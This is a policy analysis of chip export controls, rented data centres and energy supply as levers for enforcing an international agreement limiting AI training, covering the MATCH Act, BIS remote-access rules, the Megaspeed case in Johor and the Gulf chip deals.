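Both countries adopted those controls under American pressure, after the United States restricted sales to China in October 2022. In 2023 Japan began to require licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment, and the Netherlands for ASML's best DUV machines. In September 2024 the Dutch government updated its rules again, adopting a restriction that the United States had already imposed on two more DUV models, and so took over licensing them. Amuse on X presents this as a success for American diplomacy, which seems fair.

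The remaining disagreement is mostly about servicing and the DUV machines that ASML can still sell. The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act, which members of Congress introduced in April 2026, would settle it on American terms. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* describes two main parts:

- a ban on selling immersion DUV machines, the more advanced kind, to anyone in China
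- a presumption against licences for equipment, spare parts and technical support to any factory of five named Chinese companies (SMIC, CXMT, YMTC, Hua Hong and Huawei).

If allies did not adopt equivalent controls in time, the United States would impose them through the foreign direct product rule. The House text gives allies 240 days, and the Senate text gives them 150 days with a possible extension to 240. The House text also bars officials from using its waiver to accept allied rules that are weaker in practice.

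The bill was not yet law in early December 2026, but it had become much more likely to pass. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, reports that the last of the congressional leaders whose consent was needed had agreed to include it in the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. The negotiators also softened the servicing provisions, so ASML and other toolmakers would need American permission to service restricted machines rather than face an outright ban.

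The Dutch government calls the bill's extraterritorial provisions unacceptable. Its trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, said that "the US is not the boss of Veldhoven", where ASML has its headquarters. The European Commission also wants Congress to drop the bill, and Prime Minister Rob Jetten plans to raise it with Trump at the G20 summit in Miami. The objection is partly financial, as China provided 19% of ASML's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. IO+ reports that ASML's finance chief warned that a full ban on servicing could reduce the company's revenue by 14–15%.

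### Whose leverage it is

The Netherlands and Japan have mostly restricted sales of new chip-making machines to China as the United States wanted. But more than four years after the first broad US controls, they have not restricted servicing as far as it wants. Both countries can delay and weaken the controls the United States asks for, and they have done so where those controls would cost their companies most.

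The United States also has to be careful with its strongest penalty, cutting ASML off from American parts, because ASML would then struggle to build machines for Intel and for TSMC's factories in Arizona. ChinaTalk expects that even with the MATCH Act in force, the administration would probably enforce it no further than it had to.

The larger problem for an AI development agreement is that the foreign direct product rule belongs to the United States, one of the core parties. The United States can use it against Chinese or Malaysian companies, but nobody can use it against the United States. If an American developer broke the agreement with its government's approval, the hosts would need to act under their own laws. The Netherlands could refuse to supply and service machines for American factories, and Taiwan could stop shipping Nvidia's chips. Both would have to expect retaliation from the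 United States, which supplies their companies with essential parts and Taiwan with weapons.

China would have good reason to doubt that they would ever do it. It would also have good reason to reject any agreement that relied on BIS for enforcement, because BIS can rewrite its rules whenever an American administration wants. An agreement that China would sign probably needs Dutch, Taiwanese and Korean export laws that refer to the agreement and apply to both core parties, and none of these governments has such a law.

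### Tighter duties for foundries and packagers

A foundry can obey a limit on chip performance only if it knows what it is making. Until 2025 BIS told foundries to watch for products with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory, which very probably needed a licence. But BIS found that some chips with fewer transistors also exceeded the performance limit. A dishonest designer could also order a chip with just under 50 billion transistors, then pay a separate packaging company to build it into a product that exceeded the limit, and the foundry would never see that product.

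In January 2025 BIS reversed the burden of proof. Foundries and packagers must now presume that any advanced logic chip is a restricted data-centre chip. WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators* (2025) lists three ways to overcome the presumption:

- an approved or authorised designer attests that the chip is below the performance limit
- the foundry packages the chip itself, outside Macau and the countries under an American arms embargo (China is one), and verifies the number of transistors
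- an approved packager verifies the number of transistors.

Approved designers are on a list of companies that BIS considers unlikely to divert chips. Authorised designers are not on the list, but they are headquartered in Taiwan or a close American ally, have no ultimate parent in an embargoed country, and agree to give the foundry information to pass on to BIS. The number of transistors is a crude guide to performance, but BIS chose it because a foundry and a packager can check it together without trusting the designer.

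The rule of 16 November 2026 withdraws the second and third options from designers in some countries, including China, other countries in restricted groups, and five that BIS now treats as diversion risks (Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil). The same applies to designers whose ultimate parent is in one of these countries (National Law Review, 2026). Foundries and packagers also now need a licence to ship a restricted AI chip to any destination if the chip's designer is neither approved nor authorised.

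US chip export controls affect friendly countries too. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) points out that Israeli designers cannot qualify as authorised, so those that BIS has not already approved face immediate disruption. *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026) reports fears for Samsung's foundry and for South Korean packaging companies. Chipmakers had used approved packagers as a fast track for orders from designers in other countries, but BIS has largely closed this route to stop Chinese companies from ordering chips through shell companies.

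Authorised status is also temporary. In April 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) set 31 December 2026 as the deadline for designers to apply for approval, after which an applicant can count as authorised for 180 days. If BIS keeps to that timetable, then by mid-2027 almost every company that designs restricted AI chips will need either a place on an American list or a licence. BIS says the purpose is to give the US government oversight of companies in certain countries that use advanced factories elsewhere (*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, 2026).

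An agreement could build on this system, but it would have to extend it to the largest chip designers. Foundries send BIS quarterly reports on the restricted chips they make for authorised designers, according to PolicyRisk's *Government Makes Computer Chip Exports Even More Bureaucratic Nightmare*. That requirement does not cover approved designers such as Nvidia, whose chips make up most of the world's AI computing capacity. The exemption makes sense for an agency looking for smugglers, but monitors who had to account for every chip would need the same reports on the biggest and most trusted customers, and they could not depend on the US government to pass them on.

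### Taiwan's dispute with South Africa

Hosts sometimes act without American prompting. In September 2025, according to press reports, Taiwan announced that companies would need permits to export many kinds of chip to South Africa. Taiwan was objecting to South Africa's plan to move Taiwan's representative office out of Pretoria, the administrative capital. Taiwan suspended the restrictions about two days later, after South Africa asked for talks.

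Taiwan's government can evidently impose restrictions on chip exports to a particular country at short notice. But it suspended the restrictions before they took effect, so nobody learned how well it could enforce them or how long it would have accepted the lost sales. South Africa was an easy target, since it buys few of Taiwan's chips. Stopping sales to a large customer for years would be far harder, particularly if the violation did not threaten Taiwan directly.

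The case also gives other countries reason to worry. If they join an agreement that makes them more dependent on Taiwan's chips, they will want a guarantee that Taiwan won't use the same permits in its diplomatic disputes.

### How far China can do without the hosts

China is the only country outside America's network of allies and partners that makes AI chips in quantity. SMIC, its biggest chipmaker, produces processors such as Huawei's Ascend 950 on DUV machines. Industry insiders cited by Hindustan Times estimate that about 40% of chips made this way are usable, compared with the usual 80%, so each usable chip takes about twice as much wafer area. David Dai, an analyst at the broker Bernstein, thinks Chinese companies cannot make their circuits any smaller with the machines they have.

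Chinese suppliers are making progress on chipmaking machines. Bernstein estimates that their share of chipmaking-tool sales in China rose from less than a tenth in 2021 to more than a quarter in 2026. Most of the remaining weakness is in lithography. Tom's Hardware found no Chinese equivalent of ASML's immersion machines in volume production, and could not confirm that any factory uses the domestic candidate, made by SMEE.

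Hindustan Times argues that the MATCH Act would speed up this substitution and deprive foreign toolmakers of Chinese revenue that helps fund their research. Both effects are plausible, but the Chinese toolmakers' share grew this fast under the existing, milder controls, so China was going to pursue substitutes in any case. A ban would mainly change how much Chinese companies pay for inferior machines in the meantime.

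How much a cut-off would achieve depends on the agreement's compute threshold. The lower of the estimates Feith cited for Huawei's 2026 production is the equivalent of 62,000 B300s. This illustration assumes that a B300 does the work of 2.5 H100s and that Huawei puts the whole year's output into one cluster, and it keeps the earlier assumptions about H100s. The cluster would then reach 10²⁷ FLOP, the threshold in the loosest of the proposed training bans, in about six months. If the hosts withdrew machines, parts and servicing, and this cut Huawei's output by 90%, a cluster built from a year's production would take about five years.

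The smaller cluster would still reach the strictest limit, 10²⁴ FLOP, in about two days. So the hosts could make it very hard for China to break a loose limit with new chips, but could do almost nothing to stop it from breaking a strict one. China also has chips from earlier years, which cutting off supply would not remove. Enforcing a strict agreement against China would have to rely on inspections inside the country.

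The hosts have far more power over everyone else. A Gulf state or Brazil could not start making its own AI chips if TSMC stopped selling to it, even with years of effort and a lot of money. It could only smuggle chips in, buy from China or rent computing capacity abroad. If China joined the agreement and kept its chips at home, a government wanting to train a forbidden model would have very few places left to get new hardware.

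### New factories in the United States, Japan and Europe

The hosts' positions will also change as their allies build factories. In December 2026, Trump predicted that the United States would have almost 50% of chip manufacturing by the end of his term (Neenan, 2026, *Trump Signs Bill to Speed Up Permitting for Energy and Broadband Projects*). This is a politician's forecast, and it's unclear whether he meant all chips or only advanced ones. Still, American subsidies, tariffs and the demand for AI chips encourage companies to build factories in the United States.

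Factories elsewhere will matter less for AI in the near future. TSMC and its European partners planned their Dresden plant to make chips with older processes, largely for the car industry. In Japan, the government-backed company Rapidus aims to make very advanced chips from 2027, but it is new and has no record of mass production.

All of these factories need lithography machines, so they strengthen the Netherlands and weaken Taiwan. If the United States learns to do everything that Taiwan's processor factories do, Taiwan's index in the simple model of the supply chain falls from 3/8 to 1/7, and the Netherlands' rises to 3/7. Taiwan would keep more power if most advanced packaging stayed there, since processors made in Arizona would then have to go to Taiwan for packaging before anyone could use them.

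American chip factories would help the United States enforce an agreement against other countries, because it could supply compliant countries even if Taiwan refused to or came under attack. They would also make the agreement harder to enforce against the United States. If American companies could make processors, memory and finished accelerators at home, Taiwan and South Korea could no longer stop them by withholding supply. The Netherlands still could, but only slowly, as the machines in American factories wore out.

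## States that host data centres used by foreigners

A company that cannot buy AI chips may still be able to rent them. *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) cites a New York Times report that Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for the Chinese technology group Alibaba in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore. The chips were in a data centre belonging to YTL, a Malaysian conglomerate. *Malaysia calls on data centers to comply with US AI chip restrictions* (UA.News) reports that Speedmatrix's parent, the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed International, denies American allegations that it helped Chinese customers get around export controls. If the New York Times is right, the governments of Malaysia, Singapore, the United States and China all had some authority over the same chips.

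### Who controls a rented data centre

Each government's authority comes from a different source: the site, the company that runs the chips, the company that supplied them, or the customer. The table uses the reported arrangement in Johor as an example.

| Source of control | What it can order | What it can see | What it can switch off |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| State where the data centre stands (Malaysia) | Inspections, permits, seizure of equipment | Imports, electricity use, the building itself | The whole site, by cutting the power |
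| Home state of the operator (Singapore) | Which customers the company may serve, and which records it must hand over | Contracts, bills and logs of how many chips each customer uses | One customer's access, through an order to the company |
| Home state of the chip supplier (United States) | Conditions on sales and, by its own account, on later use | Sales records and whatever operators report | Nothing directly, but it can withhold new chips, replacements and software |
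| Customer (Alibaba), and China through it | What the chips compute | The model, the data and the purpose | Its own training run |

Malaysia could cut off a data centre's electricity in minutes, but this would stop every customer in the building. To stop only one, it would need to know who the customers are, and the building's owner may not know. Many data centres offer colocation, which means they rent out space, power and cooling to companies that bring their own chips. Royce Tan, an analyst quoted in The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026), notes that colocation operators may know little about who ultimately uses the computing capacity.

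In the Johor case, Malaysia could demand the customer records from Speedmatrix, which is a Malaysian company. Records are harder to get if the operator keeps them abroad, because the host then needs help from the operator's home state. That state has the kind of access that the United States got to SWIFT's records through the copy in Virginia.

A data centre operator can tell that thousands of chips are working together at full load for weeks, which looks like a large training run, but it would usually need the customer's help to find out what model is being trained. If China joined an AI development agreement, it could order its companies to declare everything they rent abroad, and monitors could then compare these declarations with the operators' bills. This would be much easier than identifying Chinese customers without China's help, which is a good reason to want China as a party even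 if most of the checking happens outside China.

Any intervention has to come before training ends, because the finished model is a file that the customer can copy home. For example, a model with a trillion parameters stored at two bytes each takes up two terabytes, which a connection of 10 gigabits per second can transfer in under half an hour. Cutting off the customer afterwards would stop the next training run but would not recover the model.

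### Location, ownership and use

Far more countries host AI data centres than have companies that run them. Researchers at the University of Oxford counted 32 countries with AI data centres in 2025, but American and Chinese companies ran more than 90% of the data centres that other organisations used for AI. Computing power is also concentrated by location. Epoch AI's 2025 survey of large AI clusters found about 75% of their computing power in the United States and 15% in China, though these shares are approximate because the survey covered only 10–20% of the world's capacity.

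In Epoch's more recent count by owner, which Koopmanschap and Barten use, unnamed owners in China hold about 5.5% of chips. Subtracting this from the 15% wouldn't show how much Chinese companies rent, because the two counts use different methods and dates. A count by owner also leaves out rented capacity. If the report about Johor is right, those chips would be counted in Malaysia by location, probably in Singapore by owner, and in China by user.

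To enforce an agreement that limits training, monitors most need to know who uses each data centre, but nobody has published a reliable map of users. A map of locations shows which governments can send in inspectors, and a map of owners shows which companies have the records. Monitors who used only one of these maps could easily ask the wrong government for help.

The United States does most of its AI computing at home, so a foreign host could do little to restrain an American developer. Malaysia could shut down an American company's data centre in Johor, but the company could move the work to Texas. A Chinese developer that depends on rented American chips has fewer alternatives. Foreign data centres are therefore more useful for enforcing an agreement against China than against the United States, and Chinese negotiators would presumably be aware of this.

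### How renting survived the chip controls

The United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022. In November 2023 it extended the licence requirement to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operate. CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) describes guidance of 31 May 2026 in which the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) confirmed that the requirement also covers these companies' foreign subsidiaries. A Chinese company therefore could not avoid the controls by importing the chips into its own data centre in Malaysia.

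A developer in China could still rent chips in other countries. Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this to an opinion that BIS gave in January 2009 and reaffirmed in 2014. BIS reasoned that a company selling computing capacity over a network exports nothing, because it does not ship any goods, software or technology to the user. This was a reasonable view of cloud computing in 2009, but by 2023 it meant that a developer in China could legally do much of what the chip controls were supposed to prevent, as long as the chips stayed abroad.

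The US House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by an overwhelming majority in January 2026 (Li, 2026, *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*), but the bill did not become law.

Southeast Asia was a convenient place to rent data-centre capacity. Singapore largely stopped approving new data centres between 2019 and 2022 because they used so much land and power, so developers went across the border to Johor, in Malaysia. Malaysia has attracted nearly US$100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). How much of this is due to Chinese demand is unknown. Malaysia's second finance minister, Amir Hamzah Azizan, argues in The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls* that Western companies dominate the country's largest data centres and mostly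 use the capacity themselves. He has an interest in playing down the Chinese share, but Malaysian data centres do a lot of ordinary cloud computing as well as AI.

The Institute for Progress, the think tank whose production figures Feith cited, estimates that Southeast Asia could supply a quarter of China's AI computing by the end of 2026. Rental contracts are confidential, so any such figure is rough. If the estimate is about right, ending the rentals would hurt Chinese developers much sooner than a ban on chipmaking machines or their servicing, because Chinese factories could keep running for a year or more without foreign help.

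### The allegations against Megaspeed

Megaspeed is suspected of two things that American law treated differently. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that American officials suspect the company of passing Nvidia chips on to China. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) describes a suspicion that it sold Chinese companies remote access. Shipping the chips to China without a licence would have broken American law, while renting them out was mostly legal on the usual reading of the rules before November 2026.

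BIS now disputes part of that reading. It maintains that a supplier already needed a licence if a Chinese company had remote use of more than half of a data centre's computing capacity, and it advises companies that broke this requirement to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about earlier deployments contestable. Lawyers could therefore disagree about whether what happened in Johor was legal, even if everyone agreed on the facts.

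The quantities of chips could be large. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports of $12 billion in deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia. Megaspeed says it takes its obligations under American rules seriously.

Malaysia is investigating Speedmatrix. The country's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said on 18 November that he had not seen documents showing that tenants of Malaysian data centres had traded or re-exported chips, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports*. He wanted to check shipping manifests and customs declarations. Those records would help establish whether chips left Malaysia, but they would not help check the New York Times report, because renting chips to Alibaba would not have required moving them.

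### The American rule of November 2026

The new rule took effect on 19 November. A supplier now needs a licence to provide advanced chips, or servers containing them, if it knows they are going to a data centre anywhere in the world that gives Chinese companies access to more than 12 million TPP. TPP, or total processing performance, is the measure of chip power in American export rules. The rule treats customers from Macau and from the other countries under an American arms embargo the same way. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) puts the number of embargoed countries at 22, including China, Russia and Iran. A customer's nationality depends on where it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters, so a Singaporean subsidiary of a Chinese company counts as Chinese.

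BIS counts data centres together if they are on one network and share work and data so that they function as a single facility. An operator with 400 chips in Johor and 400 in Jakarta for a Chinese customer may therefore need a licence, even though neither site would need one by itself.

BIS treats a change in how someone uses chips as a transfer of the chips. This has nearly the same effect as declaring that renting out computing capacity is an export, which BIS has not done. If a Malaysian operator imports 2,000 H100s for local customers and later rents them to a Chinese developer, BIS counts the change as a transfer within Malaysia that requires its permission, even though the chips stay in their racks. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that this applies even to an operator that had no part in importing the chips.

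Suppliers and data centres must also investigate their customers. A supplier has to keep records of the checks a foreign data centre makes, including whether Chinese owners directly or indirectly control any of the data centre's customers. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) warns that BIS will presume the supplier knew of a forbidden use if the data centre will not or cannot provide enough information.

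Data centre operators may need to check more than their direct customers. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) explains that the licence requirement also covers a customer from an unrestricted country that trains or supplies models for a Chinese company. An operator in Thailand might therefore need to find out whether a French software company using its data centre is working for a Chinese company. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) adds that existing contracts may not give operators the right to ask for this information.

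Data centres that already provided a "significant volume" of computing to restricted companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. BIS does not define "significant volume", although A&O Shearman thinks it probably includes anything above 12 million TPP. An operator that continues without a licence risks "future export restrictions". This threat is serious for a company that wants to buy the next generation of chips, but less so for one that plans to use its current chips until they wear out.

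### The five countries and the exemptions

The rule is stricter for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips there, whoever the customer is and whatever the chips are for, because BIS thinks these countries present a high risk of diversion. BIS will judge applications case by case, considering how effective the country's export controls are and how well its government cooperates with American enforcement. The Commerce Secretary can add more countries to the list.

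Companies with headquarters in the United States are exempt from this requirement if the supplier files monthly reports. The reports must identify the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, the product, its TPP, and the quantity and date of each transaction. Monitors of an AI development agreement would want these records, which currently go to BIS, for all companies.

The worldwide rule on remote access also applies to American companies, such as a cloud provider that rents a Chinese customer more than 12 million TPP in its Frankfurt data centre. The main exemption is for commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or posts shown to users of online shops and social media. A data centre can use the exemption only if the restricted customers do nothing else with the computing, and the supplier must report the arrangement to BIS. Systems that generate text, images,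 audio, video or software do not qualify.

The exemption saves Chinese retailers from moving a lot of harmless work, but somebody has to verify that the work is harmless. The same chips can run a shop's recommendations one week and train a language model the next, and the two uses would look the same from outside the data centre.

The rule also contains a threat to host governments. The Bureau of Industry and Security will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status in the export control system. It can also blacklist foreign companies and individuals involved. These countries have no treaty obligation to enforce American export law, but the threat may persuade some of them to do so.

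It is unclear whether the whole rule is lawful. WilmerHale notes that BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new powers, but then went ahead with the rule without them. BIS announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule, which WilmerHale takes as a sign of disagreement inside the government. A court could strike down part of the rule, or another administration could withdraw it, so an agreement that lasts for decades would need a firmer basis for controlling remote access.

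### How much training fits under 12 million TPP

A chip's TPP is its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 989 × 16 = 15,824. Dividing 12,000,000 by 15,824 gives 758.3, so a data centre could rent up to 758 H100s to Chinese companies without a licence. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) repeats a similar figure from TechCrunch, about 750.

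Suppose a customer rents 758 H100s and uses 40% of their maximum speed. They perform

758 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.4 ≈ 3.0 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second.

Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so the total for that period is about 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. This is more than twice the strictest of the proposed training limits and less than a quarter of the next strictest.

| Proposed ban on training | Time for 758 H100s to reach it |
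| --- | --- |
| 10²⁴ FLOP (Scher and colleagues) | 39 days |
| 10²⁵ FLOP (Al Ramiah and colleagues) | just over a year |
| 10²⁷ FLOP (Miotti and colleagues; Aguirre) | about 106 years |

A Chinese developer could comply fully with the American rule and, within six weeks, still violate the agreement that Scher and colleagues propose. In about five months, it could use as much computing as they estimate went into DeepSeek-R1. They would monitor any cluster of more than 16 H100s, and the American trigger is 47 times higher. That is too high for their agreement but lower than necessary for one with a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP, because a customer just above the trigger could not reach that limit.

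A TPP limit is hard to compare with a training ban because it restricts how fast a customer can compute, while the ban restricts total computation. A customer that stays below the TPP limit can still do more computation by running its chips for longer. An agreement could use TPP to decide which customers to examine, but operators would also need to record how long each customer used its chips.

A training run is also harder to detect when the work is split among several companies. BIS counts linked data centres together, but unconnected operators know only about their own customers' use. Low-bandwidth training makes this a bigger problem, because the chips no longer have to be in one place. To catch such a run, monitors would have to compare customer records from different companies and probably from different countries. A national export agency can demand these records from suppliers that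 need its licences, but an international body could get them only if the host states agreed to share them.

Thousands of data centres could supply the roughly three-quarters of a megawatt that 758 H100s need. BIS can probably concentrate on a few large operators and miss some small ones. Monitors of a strict agreement would have to cover the small operators too, because one small site would be enough for a forbidden run.

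### The AI Diffusion Rule

The November rule also formally abolished an earlier American rule meant to control computing abroad, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually known as the AI Diffusion Rule. The AI Diffusion Rule, published in the last days of Joe Biden's presidency, would have required a licence to export advanced chips to any country, with exceptions for trusted destinations and small orders. Industry and allied governments protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

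| | AI Diffusion Rule | Rule of November 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Where chip exports need a licence | Everywhere, with exceptions | Countries already under control, plus five new ones |
| What matters most | The destination and the quantity of chips | The destination, or the nationality of whoever uses the chips |
| Rented computing | Some buyers had to promise not to rent chips to users outside favoured countries | Licence needed above 12 million TPP for restricted customers |
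| Finished models | Licence needed to export the weights of some advanced models | No such control |
| Status | Never enforced | In force since 19 November 2026 |

The favoured destinations were the United States and 18 allies and partners, including Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the Netherlands. According to JD Supra, a legal publisher, the buyer in some shipments had to certify that it would not transfer the chips, or rent out access to them, outside this group. Above 253 million TPP, or about 16,000 H100s, BIS had to receive the certificate before the chips left. The exception for small orders allowed companies to export more than twice the amount that now triggers the remote access rule.

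The Diffusion Rule would have been a better starting point for tracking chips than the November rule. It covered nearly every destination and took quantity into account, so BIS would have learned a lot about where computing capacity was accumulating, whoever used it. Under the November rule, a company with no restricted customers can build a huge cluster in an unlisted country without attracting much notice. This suits an administration that worries mainly about China, but the parties to an agreement that limits training would have to worry about that cluster too.

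The Diffusion Rule would also have controlled model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, but BIS has dropped this control. Stopping people from copying files across borders is extremely hard, so the loss may be small in practice. Still, without the control, American rules rely even more on preventing the training of models.

Allied opposition might have ended the Diffusion Rule anyway. The rule divided friendly countries into more and less favoured groups, and those in the less favoured groups had reason to resent needing American permission to build ordinary data centres. The November rule imposes this requirement on five countries instead of most of the world. Other hosts can still buy American chips freely if they turn away large Chinese customers, and the United Arab Emirates gets a presumption of approval wherever it still needs a licence.

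### Malaysia's response

CIMB, a Malaysian bank, expects Malaysia to lose more from the new rule than any other country in Southeast Asia. In its worst case, data centres are disrupted for six months and developers postpone a quarter of current construction. Malaysia's economic growth would then be 0.19 percentage points lower in 2027. That is a modest loss for an economy that grew by 5.5% in the third quarter of 2026, but data centres and cloud projects made up 35% of the investment that Malaysia approved in the first nine months of that year.

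Malaysia's government has chosen to cooperate. Johari promised to inform all 117 approved data-centre projects of the requirements once the United States explained them. He left the decision to the operators: "Whoever is willing to comply, comply, then you can buy the chip." A week later, Amir said Malaysia would comply with whatever rules the supplying country set. The United States has also blacklisted several companies in the region, including three it described as Malaysian. Malaysia says only two of them are Malaysian, but it has promised to tell data centres not to rent them space or provide them services.

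This does not show that Malaysia would enforce an international agreement as willingly. It is protecting its supply of Nvidia chips, and it loses little by turning away customers that might endanger that supply. If the United States lost interest in the agreement, or wanted to use Malaysian data centres for a forbidden run itself, the same interest in protecting its chip supply would lead Malaysia to do nothing.

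Malaysia also lacks the information it would need. Its trade ministry does not yet have details of data centres' customers in China, because operators have never had to provide them and most have confidentiality agreements with their clients. A planned law would require some disclosure, but the government does not expect to put it before parliament until 2027.

Johari wants the United States to investigate chip buyers too, and to tell Malaysia which companies plan to bring chips into the country. The monthly reports on American companies would identify some of these companies, but Malaysia would have to ask BIS for the reports.

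## States that supply energy and raw materials

Any government can stop a data centre on its territory within minutes by cutting off its electricity, as Malaysia could in Johor. Denying a developer electricity everywhere is far harder, because almost every country with spare power would have to refuse to supply it.

### Why electricity is easier to replace than chips

AI chips run equally well on power from gas, coal, nuclear, hydroelectric or solar plants, and nearly every country has some of these, so no electricity supplier has a monopoly like ASML's. When Singapore turned data centre developers away, they went to Johor, so the refusal probably did little to reduce the amount of computing in the region.

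Developers can also avoid the grid by installing gas turbines next to the data centre. Three companies, from the United States, Germany and Japan, make most of the world's large turbines, and buyers can wait years for one. Many more firms make smaller turbines and engines, so if Germany and Japan refused to export turbines, they would make power more expensive but would not stop a determined buyer.

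A country that supplies energy has more leverage over large training runs than over small ones. Few countries could soon supply a gigawatt to one site. But a developer using about a megawatt could exceed the strictest proposed limit within a month, and no energy supplier has much leverage over a customer that small.

### What a host gains by having power ready

In crowded data-centre regions such as Dublin and northern Virginia, a large new grid connection can take several years because the grid operator may first have to build lines and substations. A host state that can connect a data centre immediately can therefore sell a scarce service.

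The price of electricity matters less than one might expect. Large data centres usually keep their power prices confidential, but the cost of one project gives a sense of scale. Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* puts the cost of a 1-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi at $30 billion. As an illustration, if that figure covers everything and the cluster loses all its value evenly over five years, it loses $500 million a month. At full load it uses 8.76 million megawatt-hours a year, which costs $438 million at $50 per megawatt-hour and $876 million at $100. Over five years the higher price adds about $2.2 billion, roughly the cost of leaving the finished cluster idle for four and a half months.

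A developer that already has its chips should therefore pay double for power today rather than wait a year for cheap power. If it has not bought the chips yet, the main harm from waiting is that it falls behind its competitors. This need for speed is why Gulf states can attract so much computing. Abu Dhabi broke ground in May 2025 and expected its first 200 megawatts in 2026. In France, a 1.4-gigawatt campus that an Abu Dhabi fund is helping to finance should be ready by 2028, about three years after its announcement. Humain, Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company, plans more than 6 gigawatts, according to the Saudi newspaper الاقتصادية's *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026). These are plans, and companies tend to announce more data centres than they build.

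Spare power gives a host country an advantage only while power is short elsewhere. That advantage will shrink as other countries add generation and power lines. An AI development agreement could end it sooner if it halted chip production, because there would be little new hardware to connect.

### The Emirati and Saudi agreements with Washington

The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) announced a 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, the largest such project outside the United States. G42, an Emirati AI company, leads the consortium building it with American partners. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, the national security adviser and the president's brother, controls G42, so in practice the company and the state are hard to separate.

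Saudi Arabia made its own agreement the same week. Both countries signed further memoranda with the United States in November 2025, and the Commerce Department approved the first large chip sales to G42 and Humain.

| | United Arab Emirates | Saudi Arabia |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Planned capacity | 5 GW, starting with a 1 GW cluster called Stargate UAE | More than 6 GW, including up to 1 GW with the American companies AMD and Cisco by 2030 |
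| Chips under discussion in May 2025 | Up to 500,000 a year, a fifth of them for G42, according to press reports | Several hundred thousand over some years, starting with 18,000 |
| Approved in November 2025 | Equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s for G42 | The same for Humain |
| Conditions | Cut AI ties with China, invest in American data centres, accept security and reporting rules | Security and reporting rules |
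| Operator | OpenAI and Oracle for Stargate UAE | Humain, with American partners |
| Progress by late 2026 | First chips delivered; first 200 MW due by the end of the year | Humain says construction is on schedule |

The UAE waited a year for its first chips. Its ambassador in Washington, Yousef Al Otaiba, announced their arrival in May 2026 (Ata, *UAE receives first batch of next-generation US AI chips under strategic partnership*). He said that more would follow within months and that the US and UAE governments jointly oversee the safeguards. He also expected the first 200 megawatts "very soon", but on 26 October EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026) still described them as expected in 2026.

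Even those 200 megawatts would matter to an agreement, because they could power about 200,000 H100s, enough to reach 10²⁷ FLOP, the loosest of the proposed limits, in under five months. The full campus could reach it in about six days. The G42 approval of November 2025 covers 35,000 GB300s, which would use around 70 megawatts if each needs about two kilowatts including cooling, so filling even the first 200 megawatts would require other licences.

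### Whether the deals favour Washington or the Gulf

American officials can point to that year of waiting. The United States approves chip sales in instalments, so it can withhold the next one if it dislikes what the UAE did with the last. AI chips also become outdated within a few years, so the UAE will need American permission repeatedly. It has no good alternative supplier. Huawei's entire production in 2026, on the higher of the estimates that Feith cited, would provide about 6% as much computing as a campus filled with Nvidia's B300s, again at two kilowatts each.

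Al Otaiba presents this dependence as a choice, saying "We are not hedging" (Khaleej Times, *World's largest AI campus 'now under construction' in UAE*, 2026). But the break with China may not be complete, because G42 reportedly transferred its Chinese investments to an Abu Dhabi fund that Sheikh Tahnoun also oversees.

One argument that Gulf states have leverage is that they can invest large sums in the United States. *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (Lee, 2026) reports that funds in the region are discussing a share in a $20–30 billion financing round for OpenAI. Al Otaiba also promises $1.4 trillion of Emirati investment in the United States over ten years. That is more than twice what the UAE's economy produces in a year, so it is probably best treated as an aspiration. But a much smaller sum would still give American companies a reason to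 lobby against punishing the UAE.

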